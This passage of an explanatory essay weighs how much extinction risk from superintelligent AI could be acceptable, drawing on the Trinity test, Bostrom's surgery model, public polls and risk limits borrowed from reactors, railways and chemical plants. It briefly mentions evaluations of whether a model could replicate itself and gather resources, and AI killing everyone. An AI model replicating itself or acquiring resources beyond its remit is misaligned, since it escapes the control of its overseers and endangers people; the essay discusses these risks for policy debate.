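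Häggström quotes the end of the report by Konopinski and colleagues, which called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, but said that the risks needed more research. The reports are similar in this way, but Konopinski's is dated 1946, so its wording isn't direct evidence of what the physicists believed before the test.

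Even if Compton did set a limit of 3 in 1 million, it wouldn't show what risk society accepts. A few officials made the decision in secret, during a war, on behalf of everyone on Earth. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, the limit would have allowed some 7,000 expected deaths.

The story is more useful in the reversed argument, because the benefit at stake was so large. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If someone who feared a Nazi bomb would still have refused a risk of 3 in 1 million, an AI company that accepts a 10% risk has to explain why its benefits justify one about 33,000 times as high. But the argument relies on a single remark, and Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood it.

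Tegmark is right to want companies to show their reasoning instead of saying they "feel good about it." But Bethe and Konopinski could apply well-tested physics to one reaction, while Tegmark and his students extrapolate from how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. No established theory shows that future systems will follow the same curve, so companies could agree on a Compton constant, as Tegmark hopes, and all be wrong.

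### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

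This comparison is better structured than the ones with reactors and planes because it weighs the options in a single decision against each other. Bostrom considers ordinary mortality because AI might reduce it, just as someone deciding whether to build an asteroid deflection system would consider the risk from asteroids. He doesn't argue that AI is acceptable because aging kills more people.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, death rates would stay at those of healthy 20-year-olds, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy rises when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

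Bostrom isn't recommending a 97% risk, though he labels a table of these cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk." Life expectancy is a strange guide at such extremes. A scheme that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he allows for this reluctance in his later models.

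Those models also allow for delay, which could give researchers time to make AI safer. In them, waiting another year helps people now alive only if it lowers their risk from AI by more than their risk of dying during that year. The best wait is therefore usually no more than a few years, and the best plan is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly while researchers study the actual system.

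However, the models assume that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) dies each year, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual world death rate is about 0.8%, because most people alive now will die decades from now, so the models overstate deaths during a short delay about threefold. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile at the models' death rate only if it lowers that chance to about 7.7%. At the actual rate, lowering it to 9.3% is enough.

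Delay also affects people differently. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year, so a year's delay would benefit them even if it made AI only slightly safer. Someone very old, with a 10% chance of dying within the year, would only break even if the delay removed the whole 10% risk from AI. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But surgery endangers only the patient, who has agreed to it, while a failed launch would also kill people who wanted to wait, such as the 20-year-old.

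Ordinary research or more limited AI may also produce effective anti-aging therapies. Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch superintelligence could then be much later.

The surgery comparison works least well for future people, because a patient's death, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, but in 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. On the earlier assumption of 100 trillion future lives, lowering that risk by one percentage point saves an expected trillion lives, as many as ordinary causes would take in 16,000 years at the current rate. Someone who gave future lives a thousandth of the weight of present ones would still accept a 16-year delay to achieve that reduction.

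Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But he also considers it an impractical detour to discuss future generations when AI might kill people now alive within a few years. He and Bostrom can therefore disagree about speed without disagreeing about future people. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy by itself. A pause could come too early, push the work toward less careful countries or the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

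### Asteroids, pandemics and false alarms

Tegmark (2023) complains in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that people would probably try to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth but respond to the threat from superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. The comparison is a good reason to take a large risk seriously, but it can't settle how much AI risk to accept, because deflecting an asteroid wouldn't mean giving up any benefits.

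Aaronson would accept a 2% risk from AI partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Natural dangers are far too rare to support that reason. Even at the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, the natural risk would take about 280 years to add up to 2%, and at 1 in 870,000 a year it would take about 17,600 years.

Aaronson therefore has to rely on dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure) and AI eliminated that chance, it would take about 20 years to offset a 2% extinction risk from AI. AI might instead increase some of these dangers. Bostrom, for example, warns that systems a little short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons.

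A skeptic can also cite the fears about the Trinity test and particle colliders as evidence that predictions of doom tend to be wrong. This record is some evidence, but survivor bias weakens it, because nobody would be left to count a prediction of extinction that came true. The physicists also had specific calculations showing why each disaster wouldn't happen. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so the record should reassure people less about AI than about a new collider.

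### What risk the public would accept

The questions about trade-offs in Noetel's survey are more informative than the one about aviation. Half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%. The respondents may have doubted they would get the benefits, objected to endangering other people, or cared about future generations, none of which the model includes.

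In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the delay would save an expected 360 million of the 8 billion people now alive. But about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during those ten years. Someone who expected AI to prevent nearly all of those deaths, and who cared only about people alive now, should oppose the delay. Most respondents presumably don't expect AI to prevent that many deaths.

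American polls mostly measure concern and support for regulation:

- In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
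- The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark cofounded and which campaigns for a pause, found in 2025 that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

None of these answers translates into an acceptable probability. One person could take "proven safe" to mean a risk of 1%, and another could take it to mean one in a billion.

Voters who worry about AI don't necessarily treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. This isn't evidence that people accept the risk, since they may leave an issue off their list because they think they can't do anything about it. An AI company that cited the poll as evidence of acceptance would repeat the mistake of assuming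 that everyone who drives has accepted the danger of the roads.

Warnings about extinction also seem poor at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. One explanation it offers is that people have nothing in their own lives to relate extinction to. Comparing the risk to something familiar, such as a plane, might help, but the study compared themes, so it can't show whether that would work. It also measured how well messages mobilized people, not how much risk they would accept.

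### Limits borrowed from other industries

Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. At present, AI companies' safety frameworks rarely contain a number comparable to the limits for reactors or planes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The company's framework described a dangerous capability, helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, but did not state what probability of such an attack, or what number of deaths, would make the company stop. The assessment recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but lets them set the level.

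*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, companies can use safety engineering terms for thresholds that nobody can verify. It draws on Chauncey Starr's work to explain how such limits should arise. Starr was right that acceptance depends on how people perceive a risk, but the numbers he inferred from accident statistics were too fragile to reuse for AI.

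Other researchers borrow the method of reactor safety rather than its risk limits. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want developers to trace the paths by which an AI system could cause harm and estimate the risk of each, because current assessments often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions. Tracing these paths would make the reasoning easier to check. The Lewis review's warning about understated error bounds would apply even more strongly to AI estimates, since reactor engineers at least had failure records for pumps and valves.

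The table shows what some existing limits would allow if a regulator applied them to human extinction.

| Borrowed limit | Highest allowed chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| European railway rule (one failure per billion hours), for one AI system running all year | 1 in 114,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" individual risk | 1 in 1 million |
| US goal for prompt deaths from reactor accidents | 1 in 2 million |
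| Russell's limit, based on meltdowns | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
| Dutch line for large accidents at chemical plants, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

Regulators didn't design any of these rules for extinction, and the results depend heavily on details that mattered less in the original industry. If the railway rule applied separately to each of a million copies of an AI system, it would allow about nine catastrophes a year. The British and US limits cover only the risk to an individual, while under the Dutch line the allowed frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths.

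The higher estimates of AI risk exceed all of these limits. A 10% chance of extinction in ten years is about 1,200 times the loosest limit in the table. Even the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12% by 2100, or about 1 in 64,000 a year, exceeds every limit in the table. It is below Britain's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, but meeting that limit doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable.
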